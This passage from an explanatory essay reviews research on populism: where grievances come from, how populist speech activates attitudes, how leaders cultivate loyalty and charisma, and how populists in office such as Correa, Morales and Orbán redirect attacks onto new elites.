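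The bottom row shows that Europeans already tended to agree that politicians were corrupt and that the people should decide, so a populist speaker would have had little need to persuade them of either. They were much less sure that ordinary people are good and alike. If populism requires all three beliefs, as Wuttke and colleagues argue, many distrustful citizens probably lack the belief in a united people rather than the belief in a corrupt elite.

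Neither analysis shows that readers came to feel part of a group. Hameleers and colleagues asked whether "ordinary people all pull together", but someone can agree with that without feeling that they are one of those people. The step from blame to identity is therefore supported by a good theory and results that fit it, but not by a direct measurement of identity.

Marcos-Marne and Sendra note that some studies link populism to low social trust, meaning trust in other people in general. This is puzzling, because those who praise the people might be expected to trust them more. Perhaps they feel a bond with an idea of the people rather than with their actual neighbours. If so, Joan could feel that she belongs to the good people of the county and still refuse to lend Anna her spare key.

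### Where does the grievance come from?

Populists can redirect grievances, but the grievances usually exist already. Much of the scholarly debate about their source is over whether it is economic or cultural.

Researchers can't close factories at random to see how people vote, so they look for economic shocks that hit some places harder than others for reasons unrelated to local politics. When Chinese imports surged, for example, a town that made furniture might have lost its main employer, while a similar town that made something else kept its own. If populists then gained more votes in the furniture town, the imports were probably the cause. Other studies use spending cuts, automation, or foreign-currency loans that suddenly became more expensive to repay.

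A 2024 meta-analysis covered 36 studies of economic insecurity and populism. All of them reported that insecurity increased populism, and several estimated that it explained about a third of populists' recent gains. Of their 144 separate estimates, 96 showed a significant increase, 41 showed no significant effect and 7 showed a decrease.

Such agreement is suspicious because journals prefer to publish positive results, and researchers know it. The meta-analysis found clear signs of this publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the average strength of the relationship from 0.058 to 0.016. These figures can't be read as numbers of votes, but they suggest that a simple average greatly exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The corrected figure was still distinguishable from zero, so economic insecurity probably does increase support for populists, but by less than the published studies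 imply. The estimate of a third is therefore probably too high.

Insecurity is different from poverty, which helps explain why other reviews found little connection between economics and populism. Many earlier studies tested whether poorer people were more likely to vote for populists at a given moment, while the newer ones examine what happens when people's prospects get worse. A machinist with a mortgage and a decent wage may have more to fear from a new robot than someone who has been out of work for years.

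Most of these studies also measured support for the radical right, so they can't show how much of the effect concerns the people-versus-elite frame rather than a host ideology such as nativism.

The cultural explanation is that many people feel their country has turned against their values. The best-known version, by Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, describes a backlash against the spread of secular and socially liberal ideas. Later research has not supported their claim that the backlash comes from differences between generations, but the broader explanation doesn't depend on that claim. Culture can explain things that economics can't, such as why so many people whose economic position has worsened blame immigrants rather than their employers.

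The two explanations also overlap. Six of the 36 studies found that economic shocks worked partly through culture. In Europe, for instance, exposure to industrial robots increased nativism and traditional views. The same shock can push different groups in different directions. White Americans in areas that had lost industry moved towards Trump in 2016, while non-white Americans in those areas moved towards the Democrats. In Brazil, insecure jobs made men more likely to vote for the right-wing populist Jair Bolsonaro and women less likely. In Italy, the radical right once attracted people hurt by trade, but the Five Star Movement, a newer populist party, later won over many of them.

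The Italian voters had the same losses as before, but a different party was offering to explain them. This largely fits Laclau's view that the same demands could be joined together against different enemies. An economic shock can make people receptive to blaming someone without determining whom they blame.

Ideational scholars think a grievance turns populist when a policy failure is serious and people can credibly trace it to choices made by the elite. A drought would qualify if ministers sold the reservoir to their friends during it, but not by itself. On this account, corruption and poor representation matter because they make the populist explanation believable, and some of the blame will then be deserved.

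### Does populist speech create the beliefs or wake them?

Many ideational scholars think that populist attitudes lie dormant in a large part of the public until something makes them relevant. Hawkins, Rovira Kaltwasser and Andreadis (2020), in *The Activation of Populist Attitudes*, argue that these attitudes combine with people's left or right positions to influence how they vote. They compared Chile with Greece because the two countries had very different conditions for activating the attitudes. If the theory is right, a speaker who blames the elite mostly reminds listeners of something they already half believe.

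Hameleers and colleagues interpret their results this way too, but their experiment can't confirm it. They measured populist attitudes only after people had read the news item, so a rise of 0.09 points would look the same whether the item had activated an existing belief or created a new one.

A better test is to measure the attitudes first and see who responds. If speech activates existing beliefs, people who already hold them should respond most. In *Speaking populism*, the question about culprits had its largest effect on people who had scored high on populism beforehand. This supports activation, but the question also produced more populist answers from people with low scores. They may have had weak populist beliefs to activate, or they may just have been answering the question they were asked.

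In the German and American experiments with invented candidates, by contrast, populist attitudes made no difference to which appeals people liked. *Populism and Candidate Support in the US* suggests that populist appeals may not especially attract populist voters, or that the survey questions may fail to capture a disposition that affects how people vote. The difference in results could also come from the tasks. Writing a paragraph about who ruined the economy may engage a belief that reading "End the abuse of power by the parties" in a list does not. *Contextual Determinants of Populist Attitudes' Activation across 55 Countries* says that the mechanism by which populist attitudes become votes "remains elusive".

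The evidence that distrust leads to blame and then to a shared identity is uneven. Researchers have randomly varied blame of elites and praise of the people, so they have some confidence that these change what people write and, very slightly, what they believe. The evidence that distrust differs from populism comes from surveys taken at one moment. None of the experiments followed people through the whole sequence, and the order may vary. Some people may join the group first, because their friends or family belong to it, and learn whom to blame afterwards.

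Activation is the more plausible account for most listeners, if only because so many of them already agreed with two of the three beliefs before a populist said anything. If it is right, answering or silencing populist speakers is unlikely to defeat populism, because the beliefs would still be there for the next speaker to activate. *Speaking populism* therefore recommends repairing the failures of representation that make those beliefs credible.

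## How does support become loyalty to one leader?

A leader can turn supporters into loyal followers by becoming the only source they trust when accounts conflict. Suppose Joan thinks the people of the county should run its hospital, and she supports a candidate who agrees with her. If the local newspaper reports that the candidate's plan would close a ward, she may vote for somebody else. A loyal follower would read the same report and conclude that the newspaper was lying.

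### Representation with nobody in between

In *The Populist Substantialization of Popular Sovereignty* (2021), the political theorist Nadia Urbinati argues that representatives in an ordinary democracy act for citizens but remain separate from them. Parties turn some of the public's many interests into programmes, the opposition watches the government, and citizens can criticise their representatives and eventually vote them out. Although this separation lets politicians neglect their voters, it also allows voters to monitor them.

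Populists want to close the gap between the people and their representatives. They offer what Urbinati calls embodiment, in which the leader talks and acts as if he or she were the people. The leader stays in constant contact with the public and tries to do without parties and other go-betweens. Urbinati calls this "direct representation". Weyland defines populism by much the same direct tie, but Urbinati focuses more on what the leader claims about it.

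Direct representation differs from direct democracy, in which citizens make the decisions themselves. In *On Trumpism, or the End of American Exceptionalism* (2019), Urbinati stresses that a populist leader promises to act for the people, who need only identify with the leader. Joan wants the county to run its hospital, but under direct representation one person would run it in the county's name.

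The theory also explains how populists talk about elections. Most democrats think that counting votes creates a majority, which lasts until the next count. In the populist view, the true majority already existed and the election reveals it. A leader who promises to "take back" the country therefore implies that earlier governments were never legitimate, even if they won their elections fairly.

A leader who claims to embody the people is hard to hold responsible. As Urbinati points out, a leader who is only the people's mouthpiece has done only what the people asked, so any failure must be the work of the people's enemies. LSE's *Book Review* (2020) of her book *Me the People* adds that followers have nowhere to gather and assess what the leader is doing.

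Urbinati describes the logic of a claim but doesn't measure how many followers accept it. The contrast with ordinary politics is a matter of degree, since every winning party says the country is behind it. She rejects Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser's view that populism can exist without such a leader, but her theory explains what happens when one succeeds more convincingly than it shows that every populist movement needs one.

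### Becoming the only voice

A leader can claim to be one of the people or to embody them. People can check the first claim against the leader's wealth, but they have no way to disprove the second. After coming to power, Chávez said that he was no longer himself: "Chávez became the people and now we are millions". Perón said that his movement had become incarnate in the Argentine people for ever. At his inauguration on 20 January 2017, Trump presented his taking office as the people taking power, telling the crowd that "we are transferring power from Washington, D.C. and giving it back to you".

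If the leader and the people are one, anyone who stands between them is an obstacle. In the same speech, Trump said that what mattered was "not which party controls our government" but whether the people controlled it, which made even the party that had nominated him seem unimportant. Urbinati thinks parties had already made this easier by loosening their organisations, appealing to everyone and letting open primaries choose their candidates, which left party members with less control over leaders.

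Leaders discredit experts and journalists in a similar way. In 2012 Trump wrote on Twitter that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. If that were true, climate scientists would be dupes or accomplices, and people could disregard their work. The Austrian Freedom Party attacked the media but spared a friendly tabloid, so it evidently objected only to journalists who might contradict it.

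The leader then speaks to followers without these go-betweens. Urbinati reports that Chávez spent more than 1,500 hours denouncing capitalism on his own television programme, *Aló Presidente*. Matteo Salvini, the leader of Italy's Lega, addressed "his Italians" on Facebook more than once a day. Politicians of every kind use television and social media, but direct contact helps to produce loyalty when it replaces other sources of information instead of adding to them.

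The leader does most of the talking, though it can feel like a conversation to supporters. Urbinati sees the same paradox in the new digital parties, which promise to link citizens and leaders as equals online. With no organisation in between, these parties have tended to end up with a strong leader addressing an audience.

Finally, the leader treats personal criticism as an attack on the people. If the leader embodies the people, as the leader claims, then anyone who opposes the leader also opposes them. Perón called his adversaries the "anti-people", and Erdoğan implied that his critics were not part of the people when he asked them who they were.

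Such language may bind followers more tightly. In *The Survival of Charismatic Attachments* (2021), the political scientist Caitlin Andrews-Lee draws on psychological research to argue that people who feel constantly under attack become anxious, which unites them and makes them more hostile to outsiders. An accusation that would ruin an ordinary politician could therefore strengthen a populist leader, at least among those who already identify with the movement.

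Suppose Joan's candidate wins and promises to cut the wait for a hip replacement from 31 weeks to 14. A year later the wait is 29 weeks. The newspaper prints the figure, the nurses' union confirms it, and a councillor from the candidate's own party complains. If Joan still trusts any of them, she will learn that the promise has failed. But the populist frame already counts all three as part of the corrupt elite, so the candidate doesn't have to refute each one. If Joan accepts the frame, the only account she still trusts is the candidate's, which is that waits are falling fast and saboteurs are hiding the evidence. She will probably find it persuasive, since populist arguments work best when listeners already like the speaker.

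### Why would anyone trust an obvious liar?

Joan's case assumes that followers are deceived, but some know that their leader is lying and still consider the leader authentic. *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) tries to explain why.

"The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue" distinguishes two kinds of lie. A special-access lie concerns something the speaker is in a better position to know than the audience, such as Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Such a liar hopes to be believed, and so shows some respect for the rule that people should tell the truth. A common-knowledge lie concerns something anyone can check, such as Trump's claims about the size of the crowd at his inauguration. In the purest case, the speaker knows that the listeners know it is false. The speaker is then openly breaking the rule,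 and so are listeners who applaud.

Hahl and colleagues use "demagogue" to mean someone who appeals to private beliefs that respectable people are not supposed to express. People who think the system treats them fairly have no reason to admire a demagogue who also tells obvious lies. But people who think the system is rigged may see its rules of good conduct as another way to keep them quiet, and to them the liar may seem to be telling a larger truth about who holds power.

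Hahl and colleagues tested the idea in two online experiments in early 2017, with 424 and 400 participants. Participants ranked paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and were then told that their ranking revealed one of two personality types. In fact, the researchers assigned the types at random. Participants then read about an invented student election between a candidate of their own type and one of the other type.

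The main issue was whether to ban alcohol on campus. In a debate, the candidate who opposed a ban dismissed research linking alcohol to sexual assault because it had not passed peer review. Half the participants had read that this was true. The others had read that the research had passed peer review, so they knew he was lying. For them, he also added a sneer about the two professors' "radical feminist agenda" and what girls really want. (One of the professors was a man.)

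The researchers also varied whether people of the candidate's type had a grievance. In the first experiment, the candidate was an outsider, and his opponent, the incumbent, was either a selfless public servant or someone with useful connections who had ignored a student's plea for help with financial aid. In the second, the candidate came from the established group, and the college either defended its traditions or seemed to side with newcomers against them. The table shows how authentic he seemed to participants of his own type, on a scale from 1 to 7.

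| | Honest candidate | Lying demagogue |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, self-serving incumbent | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| Outsiders, public-spirited incumbent | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Established group, college favours newcomers | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Established group, college defends tradition | 4.72 | 3.68 |

Participants in the candidate's own group found him more authentic when he lied, but only if the group had a grievance. Without one, they found him less authentic when he lied. Participants in the other group never found the liar more authentic than the honest candidate, even when the candidate's group had a grievance.

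The pattern was similar for men and women, and for people who had voted for Trump and for Hillary Clinton, though these subgroups were small. The liar's supporters also saw his faults. In the first experiment, aggrieved outsiders rated him less considerate than the honest candidate, by 3.07 to 3.36. Hahl and colleagues call this kind of candidate the "authentic jerk".

The effect was much larger in the first experiment than in the second, partly because the honest outsider seemed less authentic when the incumbent was self-serving. His polite objection may have seemed too weak a response to the incumbent's conduct. The first experiment also tested the lie and the sneer separately. Each made the candidate seem more authentic to aggrieved outsiders, but the two together had a larger effect.

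Participants were rating strangers in an imaginary college, and people can find a candidate authentic without voting for him. Still, they had belonged to their group for only a few minutes, and a bogus test about paintings had placed them in it. A grievance that weak seems unlikely to produce such a large difference, so real grievances might well have at least as strong an effect.

A survey of 402 people eight days after the 2016 election suggests that something similar happened outside the laboratory. The researchers showed respondents Trump's tweet about the Chinese and global warming and told them it was false. About 69 per cent of his voters rated it highly false, and 5 per cent highly true. Yet 62 per cent considered him highly authentic, while 30 per cent of Clinton's voters said the same of her. Trump's voters were more likely to consider him authentic if they saw the tweet as a challenge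 to the elite. The sample wasn't representative, and people who have just been told that a statement is false may be reluctant to say they believe it, so the 69 per cent may include some who had believed the tweet before the survey.

### What the liar gives up

Listeners have good reason to discount a candidate's promise to fight the establishment. Any candidate can make it, and a polite one can still make peace with the establishment later and accept its invitations and directorships. Publicly insulting the establishment's values makes that much harder, so breaking the rules is better evidence of commitment than a promise.

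Hahl and colleagues argue that respectable members of the establishment have to keep their distance from a flagrant rule-breaker to avoid being tainted, and that their disgust then confirms to aggrieved voters that the candidate is really on their side. Critics who denounce the candidate's lies therefore help to prove the candidate's independence from the establishment, but saying nothing would leave the lies unchallenged.

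Hahl and colleagues think Trump suited the part because cultural elites had despised him for years. At the White House Correspondents' Dinner in 2011, Barack Obama mocked him in front of a room full of them. But someone who was never going to be welcome gives up little by being rude, so what a leader has sacrificed may matter less than being unable to win elites' approval. It may also help that followers who feel despised can see a leader who is despised too, even a billionaire, as one of them.

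The experiments fit this account but don't rule out others. They varied what the candidate said, not how the college authorities reacted, and participants were not asked whether he had ruined his relationship with the authorities. A direct test would keep the lie the same but have the dean condemn it in one version and treat it as unimportant in the other. If losing the authorities' goodwill makes a liar seem authentic, he should seem more authentic when the dean condemns the lie.

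The argument also applies only to lies that publicly defy the elite. A leader who secretly takes bribes and denies it is telling a special-access lie, one about facts that only insiders can know, and this doesn't make the leader a champion to followers. By inference, proof of the bribe should do more damage than yet another correction of a false claim about crowds, if followers still trust anyone who could prove it.

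### Who decides that a leader has charisma?

Charisma, a common explanation for loyalty to a leader, depends on how followers see the leader, though people often treat it as a personal trait. The sociologist Max Weber, who brought the word into the study of politics, held that leaders have charisma if their followers credit them with extraordinary gifts, whether or not they have any. The Loop's *Myth*, an article on populist leaders, likewise describes charisma as followers' validation of a leader's qualities.

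One objection to linking charisma with populism is that most populist leaders are rather ordinary. Urbinati replies that only the people can determine whether a leader has charisma, and that they respond to an image formed by the leader's words at a particular time. On this view, researchers have to study the followers, because they can't detect charisma by watching speeches.

Followers can also withdraw their support. Weber thought they expected proof of a leader's powers, and scholars influenced by him have usually assumed that the bond fades when the leader dies, unless an organisation takes it over. Andrews-Lee disputes that assumption. In 2016, when Chávez had been dead for three years and Perón for forty-two, she held thirteen focus groups with people who called themselves Chavistas or Peronists.

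Participants still described their loyalty in terms of the founder. They told stories of what he had done for them or their parents, and passed them on to their children. Supporters also keep mementos of him, including gifts such as books, marbles and sewing machines. Andrews-Lee concludes that these habits preserve a personal attachment without a party's help, and that followers then look for a new leader who resembles the founder.

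She tested the second part of this claim in an experiment with 999 followers of the two movements, reported in *The Reactivation of Charismatic Attachments* (2021). Respondents learned about an invented presidential candidate who either had or had not kept bold promises to solve people's most pressing problems, and who either did or did not use images and sounds associated with the founder. Kept promises and reminders of the founder strengthened followers' feelings for the movement, made the candidate seem more charismatic and increased support.

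This is good evidence that a dead leader can still move people. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because both studies recruited people who already identified with the movement, which left out anyone whose attachment had faded. Still, Peronists and Chavistas each made up about a third of their country's voters, so the remaining followers were not a small group. Many of the Argentines had also lived under later Peronist presidents, and good experiences under them could renew the old loyalty.

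In an earlier chapter of the same book, *The Emergence and Revival of Charismatic Movements* (2021), Andrews-Lee used a 2007 survey of Venezuelans, taken while Hugo Chávez was alive, to compare reasons for their ties to Chavismo. She found that charisma mattered far more than the movement's programme or organisations.

Evidence from Europe gives less support to charisma as an explanation. In a 2007 analysis of three Dutch elections, two political scientists found that voters' opinions of a leader had no more influence on support for right-wing populist parties than on support for established ones. Nor did those opinions matter more for populist leaders with a reputation for charisma than for those without. The comparison with established parties comes close to providing the control group that Aslanidis found missing, and it suggests that popular leaders help every kind of party.

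The Dutch result may not hold across western Europe. Michel, Garzia and colleagues (2020), in *Leader effects and voting for the populist radical right in western Europe*, pooled data from several countries and found that opinions of the leader mattered more to populist radical-right voters than to others. In both studies, causation could also run the other way, since people who choose a party for its immigration policies may come to like whoever leads it.

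These studies also measure something milder than devotion, typically how much voters like a leader. A voter can like a leader very much without being devoted to them. Andrews-Lee, by contrast, studied committed followers of two presidents who had controlled a state and distributed benefits. Her results and the Dutch ones are compatible if intense personal attachment is real but uncommon and European populist parties attract most of their votes without it.

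Dutch voters also seem to have judged populist leaders by fairly ordinary standards. Bos and Van der Brug (2010), in *Public images of leaders of anti-immigration parties*, surveyed 382 people about the 2006 election and found that support for right-wing populist parties depended heavily on whether voters considered their leaders legitimate and effective. This suggests that being a pariah helps a leader only up to a point, because conduct that convinces aggrieved voters of a leader's sincerity may make many others think the leader is unfit for office.

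### Distrusting the elite and wanting a strongman

*Anti-establishment versus authoritarian populists and support for the strong(wo)man* (2025) tests whether people who stop trusting politicians eventually want one strong person to replace them. It uses surveys of about a thousand people in each of nine countries, conducted between September 2022 and May 2024.

The researchers used six questions. Two asked about the familiar populist claims that selfish politicians protect the rich and powerful and that citizens should decide the most important issues by referendum. The other four asked about overriding minority rights, accepting a strong leader who makes questionable decisions, politicians' technical competence, and nationalism. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, put the first two together in every country. The other four mostly formed a second group,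 though less clearly in Argentina and Poland.

Respondents also said how much they would like a particular right-wing populist to lead their country. The table shows how each set of attitudes affected that preference after the researchers accounted for views on immigration, the European Union and other matters.

| Leader | Anti-establishment attitudes | Authoritarian attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Le Pen, France | More support | No clear effect |
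| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | More support | Less support |
| Giorgia Meloni, Italy | Less support | More support |
| Viktor Orbán, Hungary | Less support | More support |
| Santiago Abascal, Spain | No clear effect | More support |
| Andrzej Duda, Poland | No clear effect | More support |
| Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil | No clear effect | More support |
| Javier Milei, Argentina | No clear effect | More support |
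| Donald Trump, United States | No clear effect | No clear effect |

There was no country where both sets of attitudes increased support for the leader. Hostility to politicians hardly predicted support for Milei, even though he had campaigned with a chainsaw against the "political caste". The American result surprised the researchers, who suggest that most people back Trump because he is the Republican candidate or because they share his views on race and immigration.

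The two attitudes look separate partly because the researchers chose a form of factor analysis that makes the two scores uncorrelated. The scores therefore can't show how many people both distrust the elite and want a strongman. Earlier surveys did find populist citizens who favoured both referendums and authoritarian procedures. The label "authoritarian populism" is also doubtful, since one of the four statements is that politicians have the technical knowledge to solve the country's problems. Someone who agrees with that doesn't fit Mudde's definition of a populist well.

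These weaknesses don't affect the main lesson, which is that distrust does not naturally lead to a wish for personal rule. The most distrustful people were the keenest on these leaders in only two of the nine countries, and in both the leader was a challenger who had never governed and who promised to return decisions to ordinary people. Joan, with her dislike of the board and her faith in referendums, resembles Le Pen's supporters more than Orbán's. A neighbour who trusts the board well enough but wants someone to take a forceful stand may be more likely than Joan to support a strongman.

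Leaders can still draw on both groups. A challenger might attract people like Joan with talk of referendums and people like her neighbour with talk of order, then keep the second group after losing the first. The survey can't confirm this, because it didn't follow anyone over time. The researchers think that Meloni and Orbán repelled anti-establishment voters because they had become the establishment. That is plausible for Orbán, who had governed for years, but less so for Meloni, who took office in October 2022, a few weeks at most before the Italian survey.

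### When supporters don't become followers

A leader who claims to be the people's only voice can lose support to other outsiders who make the same claim. In the French case, the researchers suggest that voters who wanted harsher, more authoritarian nationalism could turn from Le Pen to Éric Zemmour, her rival on the far right. Le Pen had spent years softening her image to reach more voters. If breaking rules shows commitment, softening may make a leader seem less committed and leave room for a newcomer who is more willing to break them. In Canada, the small People's Party seems to have offered similar voters an alternative to Poilievre.

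Broken promises are a more obvious danger, although the leader can blame saboteurs for a while. Andrews-Lee argues that founders of charismatic movements need early, visible successes, and that these protect them only temporarily when results get worse. Successors need successes of their own. Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's chosen heir, inherited the movement and its symbols but presided over a disastrous decline. Chávez could no longer disappoint his followers after he died, and some of the Venezuelans in Andrews-Lee's focus groups stayed loyal to him and still called themselves Chavistas even though they no longer supported Maduro.

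Many other supporters back the leader for a policy, not out of personal loyalty. In eight of the nine countries, hostility to immigration predicted support for the populist leader even after controlling for both sets of populist attitudes. People who vote on that basis may tolerate or even enjoy the speeches, but another party could win them over if it promised the same policy and looked more likely to deliver it.

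## How does a leader in office go on attacking the elite?

A populist who wins an election becomes part of the elite by any ordinary standard. The leader now appoints ministers, commands the police and spends public money, so followers who distrust people in power have a new reason to distrust the leader.

Suppose Joan's candidate now runs the county hospital. Castanho Silva (2017), in *Contemporary Populism*, sets out three choices for a supporter like Joan. She can turn against the candidate, as she would against anyone in charge. She can stop resenting elites, since the right person has won. Or she can decide that the board never held the real power, and that the true elite is the newspaper or the ministry in the capital. Only the last choice lets her keep both her candidate and her view of politics. It fits populism well, because populists distinguish the elite from the people by morals,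 so a good person can take office without becoming part of the elite.

### Who is supposed to hold the real power?

Leaders encourage followers to make that last choice by naming somebody else as the one really in charge. The examples in the table come from Castanho Silva and from *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power* (Jungkunz, Fahey and Hino, 2021).

| Who really rules | Leader in office | What the leader said |
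|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rafael Correa, Ecuador | An "immoral opposition" was in league with a "nefarious press and corrupt judges" |
| Civil servants | Donald Trump, United States | The Washington bureaucracy was a "swamp" and a "deep state" |
| The media | Correa | Newspapers "illegitimately rule" in their own interests |
| Financiers | Correa | The central bank was "not responsive to democratic controls, but to international organizations" |
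| Foreign bodies | Evo Morales, Bolivia | The American drug agency "doesn't fight drug trafficking, but controls it for political purposes" |

These accusations also help a leader answer almost any bad news, either by blaming the elite for a problem or by denying that there is one. Correa accused bankers of manufacturing crises for profit, and the press of lying about his government's achievements.

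Some of the groups that populist leaders attack as elites have little obvious power. During the 2020 Polish presidential campaign, Andrzej Duda implied that sexual minorities were a conspiring elite with a "destructive" ideology. Toru Hashimoto, a regional leader in Japan, attacked schoolteachers along with trade unions and local officials. These cases support Schedler's complaint that the populist elite can be anybody.

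### Correa's enemies, and Orbán's

Correa governed Ecuador from 2007 to 2017, and his targets changed as he defeated them. He was an economist whom few Ecuadorians had heard of two years before the 2006 election. In that campaign, he attacked the *partidocracia*, or rule by the parties, as the elite, and he ran no candidates for Congress to show that he meant it.

After Correa won, he kept campaigning. Ecuadorians voted in national elections and referendums six times between 2006 and 2009, and he presented each vote as a turning point in the country's history. His side called the vote on an assembly to write a new constitution the "mother of all battles". In his inaugural address, he had called the central bank's independence a form of corruption, and he soon ended that independence.

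Correa then began to run short of opponents. The old parties collapsed, as he acknowledged in 2014. The state had taken over much of the economy, and many of the remaining businesses had come to terms with him. He still brought up the bankers, but the press, the one group that had resisted him consistently from the start, became his main domestic enemy. He promised to spend as many years as necessary exposing "the rule of the bourgeois press". When journalists described themselves as a counterweight to political power, he asked what the counterweight was to the press, casting the president as the one who holds the powerful to account.

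Morales's speeches changed in a similar way. Foreign companies appeared as an elite in all of the first four speeches that Castanho Silva examined, but less often after Morales nationalised Bolivia's oil and gas. The United States remained a target throughout. Judging from these two presidents, an enemy is no longer useful to a leader once defeated, so the most useful enemies are those that elections and decrees cannot remove.

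Viktor Orbán's choice of enemies in Hungary fits this pattern. Castanho Silva notes that Orbán attacked the Socialist Party as corrupt before he returned to office in 2010, and the European Union as corrupt afterwards. Orbán and his party, Fidesz, also attacked academics and some journalists as a liberal elite conspiring against him. The Socialists could stop being a convincing threat once they lost an election, but Hungarian voters could not remove the EU's leaders, so Orbán could win repeatedly and still present himself as the challenger.

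Castanho Silva also used holistic grading to test whether the two Latin American presidents remained populist in office. Sixteen of Correa's speeches from 2007 to 2014 averaged 0.8 on the 0-to-2 scale, and 18 of Morales's from 2006 to 2014 averaged the same. Both clearly remained populist, but Correa's scores varied sharply with the occasion. His six speeches at inaugurations, on national holidays and in a campaign all scored at least 1.2, while the ten he gave abroad or at ribbon-cuttings all scored 0.6 or less.

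With only two speeches a year, an apparent trend may just reflect which occasions the sample included. Correa's average score fell from 1.05 in 2013 to 0.35 in 2014, but the 2013 speeches included one at an inauguration, and the 2014 speeches were given on a visit to Havana and at a ribbon-cutting. He attacked some elite in almost every speech, and the low scores came mostly from speeches in which he hardly mentioned the people.

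### Do followers accept the new enemies?

Castanho Silva compared the speeches with answers to the Latinobarómetro, a survey covering most of Latin America. If followers accept a leader's account of who the elite is, people who distrust the groups he attacks should be more likely to vote for him. The table shows how strongly distrust of these groups predicted support, with 0 meaning no connection, after accounting for views on the economy and corruption, ideology and other matters.

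| Survey | Morales: newspapers and companies | Correa: newspapers, banks and companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.19 | – |
| 2008 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 2010 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 2013 | 0.14 (newspapers only) | 0.17 (newspapers only, not significant) |
| 2015 | 0.10 (newspapers only, not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

The connection lasted for several years and then faded. The change in questions may explain part of the decline, but not Correa's figure for 2015, when the survey asked about banks and companies again. By then, Ecuadorians' support for him depended much more on whether they thought the country's economy was doing well. He had been attacking the press for eight years, and voters seem to have started judging him as they would any other president.

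Opinions of the United States provide a clearer test, because the two presidents spoke about the country differently. Morales attacked it constantly, and in all five surveys Bolivians who disliked it were more likely to support him. Correa had studied there and generally spoke well of it, though he attacked imperialism and the International Monetary Fund. Ecuadorians' opinions of the United States made no difference to their support for him. Followers apparently shared their own leader's particular enemies, not just a general hostility to powerful outsiders.

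The surveys can't show who influenced whom. Bolivians may have disliked the United States because Morales attacked it, or supported Morales because he attacked a country they already disliked. Supporters of any president may also come to distrust newspapers that criticise him.

### Trusting the government but not the rest of the state

People who trust one part of the state, such as the courts, tend to have more trust than average in the others, such as parliament, the police and the government. Castanho Silva tested whether this still held among populists' supporters after their leader won.

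He used surveys from just before and just after the first victories of Morales and Correa, which asked about trust in six institutions: the government, parliament, the parties, the courts, the police and the army. From the answers, he estimated how closely trust in the government went with trust in political institutions generally. An estimate of 1 would mean that the two always went together, and 0 that they were unrelated.

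| | Before the victory | After the victory |
|---|---|---|
| Morales's supporters | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Other Bolivians | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Correa's supporters | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Other Ecuadorians | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Among the winners' supporters, trust in the government became almost unrelated to trust in the rest of the state. They seem to have stopped counting the government as part of the political establishment once their leader was running it.

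Supporters of any winning party might do the same, so Castanho Silva also examined six other Latin American elections in which power changed hands. The winner's supporters did not separate the government from other institutions so sharply in any of them. Paraguay came closest, but the link between the two was weak after the election among the losing side as well. This is good evidence that ordinary party loyalty does not fully explain the pattern in Bolivia and Ecuador, although two cases are very few.

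The results also call for caution because the surveys questioned different people each time. Correa had many more supporters after his victory than before it, so some of the change may come from new supporters rather than from old ones who changed their minds. A stricter statistical test also found no significant difference between the Ecuadorian groups. Castanho Silva's later article, *He's Not One of Them!*, reports that the separation can last for a few years. He explains it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs, which Joan could relieve by deciding that her candidate isn't really part of the elite.

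So the new trust seems to be in the leader more than in the state. The surveys asked about "the government", not Morales or Correa by name, but in a presidential system many people probably treat the president and the government as the same. Bohigues and Sendra (2025) argue in *Presidential approval and power concentration as leverage of political support* that in some Latin American countries, people's opinion of the president can stand in for a broader political judgement. How far this happens depends on how much power the president has concentrated.

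Trust in the other institutions may still rise. In every later survey, people who trusted parliament and other parts of the state were more likely to support Morales or Correa. Both presidents' parties had won control of the legislature by then, so trusting parliament no longer meant trusting the old elite. Baccini, Hicks and Rettl (2025) also found that left-wing populist parties in Latin America raised political trust among their voters, especially when in power. They attribute this to redistribution combined with anti-elite rhetoric, which made the promise to redistribute more believable. Their explanation might not apply to Orbán, who came from the right.

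This trust is probably conditional. Ruth Lovell and Singer (2025) argue that distrust helps populists win office, but that once they control the institutions, their support depends on trust in the new order and on whether people think democracy is working well. That would explain why attacking the press helped Correa less over time. Unlike a challenger, who can benefit from almost any failure of the state, an incumbent has to persuade people that somebody else caused it.

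### Why surveys lose sight of these supporters

Surveys usually measure anti-elitism by asking about politicians. This works while populists are in opposition, but it can fail badly once they govern. Jungkunz and colleagues showed this with answers from 55,515 people in 30 countries, collected around 34 elections.

Two of the statements were "Most politicians do not care about the people" and "Politicians are the main problem in [country]". Before her candidate won, Joan would have agreed strongly with both. Now the first politician she thinks of may be her candidate, so she disagrees, even if she believes that journalists and civil servants are plotting against the county. None of the statements mentions journalists or civil servants, so she no longer counts as anti-elitist. Under Wuttke and colleagues' lowest-score rule, her low score on this one component gives her a low score for populism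 as a whole.

In most countries, people with stronger populist attitudes were more likely to vote for populist parties. In Hungary, Turkey and Montenegro, where populists governed, they were less likely to vote for the ruling populists. Hungarians with stronger populist attitudes were less likely to vote for Fidesz, the ruling party, but more likely to vote for Jobbik, another right-wing populist party, which was in opposition. In Greece, populist attitudes predicted votes for the left-wing party Syriza while it was in opposition. Once it was in government, five of the six scales the researchers used to measure those attitudes showed no connection with voting for it, or a slightly negative one.

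Trump's voters were an exception. He was president at the 2020 election, but populist attitudes distinguished Republican voters even more clearly than in 2016. Jungkunz and colleagues point out that Trump kept attacking senior politicians, including Republicans, so his supporters could still call politicians the problem. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

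The statistics fit two accounts. Jungkunz and colleagues think supporters keep their hostility and redirect it at other elites. But populist attitudes could also fade once voters get the change they wanted. The surveys didn't ask about journalists, academics or bankers, so they can't show which is right. Castanho Silva's results favour redirection, at least for the first few years in Bolivia and Ecuador. Van Hauwaert and Huber (2025), in *Populism and Democracy on the Individual Level*, conclude that researchers still know little about how citizens' attitudes differ when populists govern.

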